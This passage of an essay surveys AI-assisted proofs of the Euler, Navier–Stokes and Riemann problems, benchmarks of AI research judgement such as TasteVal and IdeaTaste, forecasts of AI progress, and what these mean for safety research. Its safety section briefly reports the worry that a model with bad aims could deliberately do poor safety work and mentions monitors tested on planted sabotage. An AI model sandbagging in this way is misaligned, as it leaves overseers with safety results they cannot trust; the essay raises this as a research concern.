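In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians have "digested" them. The first is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it with heavy AI assistance, and people can read it. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations. The paper still needs work, but its strategy is clear. It follows one of the routes that experts already expected to succeed, so the broad idea came from earlier human research. The Riemann proof ranks last.

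Two months earlier, in September, Tao (2026) had warned about these fluid problems. An answer would do little for weather forecasting, because forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can do. Much of the value would come from what mathematicians learned in finding the answer, and Tao worried that a largely AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The readable Euler proof is encouraging because it suggests that AI assistance needn't have this effect if people explain the result.

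Philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the Lean code isn't a proof because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This definition seems too strict, since mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis even if they don't understand why it holds. But it reasonably describes what is still missing. Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly and expects others to simplify it drastically, so the judgement that experts have learned very little may not last.

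### How much credit belongs to verifiable rewards

Outsiders cannot tell whether verifiable rewards produced these successes, because the companies have not disclosed enough about training. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company said that it was a new general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or targeted at that problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI had similarly described the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a general-purpose system developed with reinforcement learning. The Decoder reported criticism at the time that the company had not explained that model's architecture, training data or costs.

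"Reinforcement learning" could include any mix of a learned judge for written proofs, a preference model and a program that matches answers. The models had also been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics before reinforcement learning began, and Alpöge's guidance and the coordinator's use of many copies of Claude came after it. A fair conclusion is that heavy training on checkable tasks is compatible with finding new and fruitful ideas. That rules out the strongest version of the worry, but it doesn't show that the models learned to find those ideas from the reward.

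The 2026 proofs also show that leading models can solve problems nobody had solved before, whatever explains their success. The pass@*k* studies of small models could not have shown this.

### First Proof and the choice of questions

Companies tend to announce their successes, a weakness in this record that First Proof was designed to avoid. For the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but not published, and AI developers had a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the company's attempts at all ten and notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least five of the attempts were probably right, after withdrawing a claim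 to a sixth.

The second round relied on reports from 30 human referees instead of a company's opinion of its own work, so it is a much better test of whether the proofs are right. Neither round tests the choice of questions, because the organisers supplied them. Each problem also came with the assurance that somebody had already found a proof no longer than about five pages, an assurance mathematicians don't have when they start on an open problem.

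### Choosing experiments

The most direct measurement of judgement comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model on. It separates judgement from programming skill by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, which can be a model or a person, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but can't write the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the result. The Researcher has 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

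Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 10 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2.

| Model | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
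| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so models' speed at reaching a good result is improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

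This is evidence of research judgement, because the Researcher has to decide what to try before knowing whether it will work. But the Researcher also gets frequent feedback, in the form of a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how they calculated it on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The lower figure also understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't see their scores, because the experts it was compared with could see theirs.

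The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. In the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to tell a real improvement from luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. It found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no submission with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result may reflect what the tasks require more than what models can do. The study also did not require anyone to choose a research problem.

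*IdeaTaste* comes closer to testing that choice. AI agents read literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals matched the papers much more often on which problems to study than on how to approach them.

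Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, and found little sign that these were good ideas everyone else had missed. But the reviewers judged the ideas before anyone had tried them, and Si and colleagues found that such judgements are a poor guide to how projects turn out. At least four of the six models were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results probably understate what the leading models can do.

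### Two forecasts from the same record

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that verifiable rewards are poorly suited to science, changed his forecast for AI. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

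Patel's view here is consistent with his argument about Copernicus, because an experiment in AI development often produces a score within hours. That makes it much closer to TasteVal than to astronomy before the telescope. The mathematical results give less support to the prediction about every other field, because researchers in many fields can't check their ideas as quickly.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. That date fits more easily with 2026's proofs if choosing problems and working without a score turn out to be much harder to automate than solving problems people have already posed.

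### Safety research without an answer key

The difference matters a good deal for AI safety, because researchers there often have no exact check. They can measure whether a monitor catches planted sabotage, but it is much harder to measure whether they have correctly predicted how a future system will behave, or whether a model that appears honest really is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction within the work of making AI systems behave as intended, in the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*. Empirical research gets some feedback from experiments, while conceptual research depends much more on people's judgement of arguments. Carlsmith thought the empirical part would be easier to automate safely and might then help with the conceptual part. He also considered the possibility that a model with bad aims would deliberately do poor safety work, which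 is especially hard to detect where nobody can check the result.

Capabilities research has more tasks with a clear score. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully assess this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

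*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who concluded from the proof that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, and safety research depends more on things that nobody can definitely test, the same methods could speed up the development of dangerous systems more than they speed up safety research. Some safety work would still speed up, since parts of it have good tests.

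*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one of the harder parts, judging whether a proposal for safety research is any good. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test kept only comparisons the researchers felt strongly about. Even then, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the test's answer only 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

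The people who set the standard could be wrong, so a model that agreed with them perfectly might still choose poor projects. The scoring and discussion produced only 92 comparisons, and a developer would need far more to train a model on such judgements.
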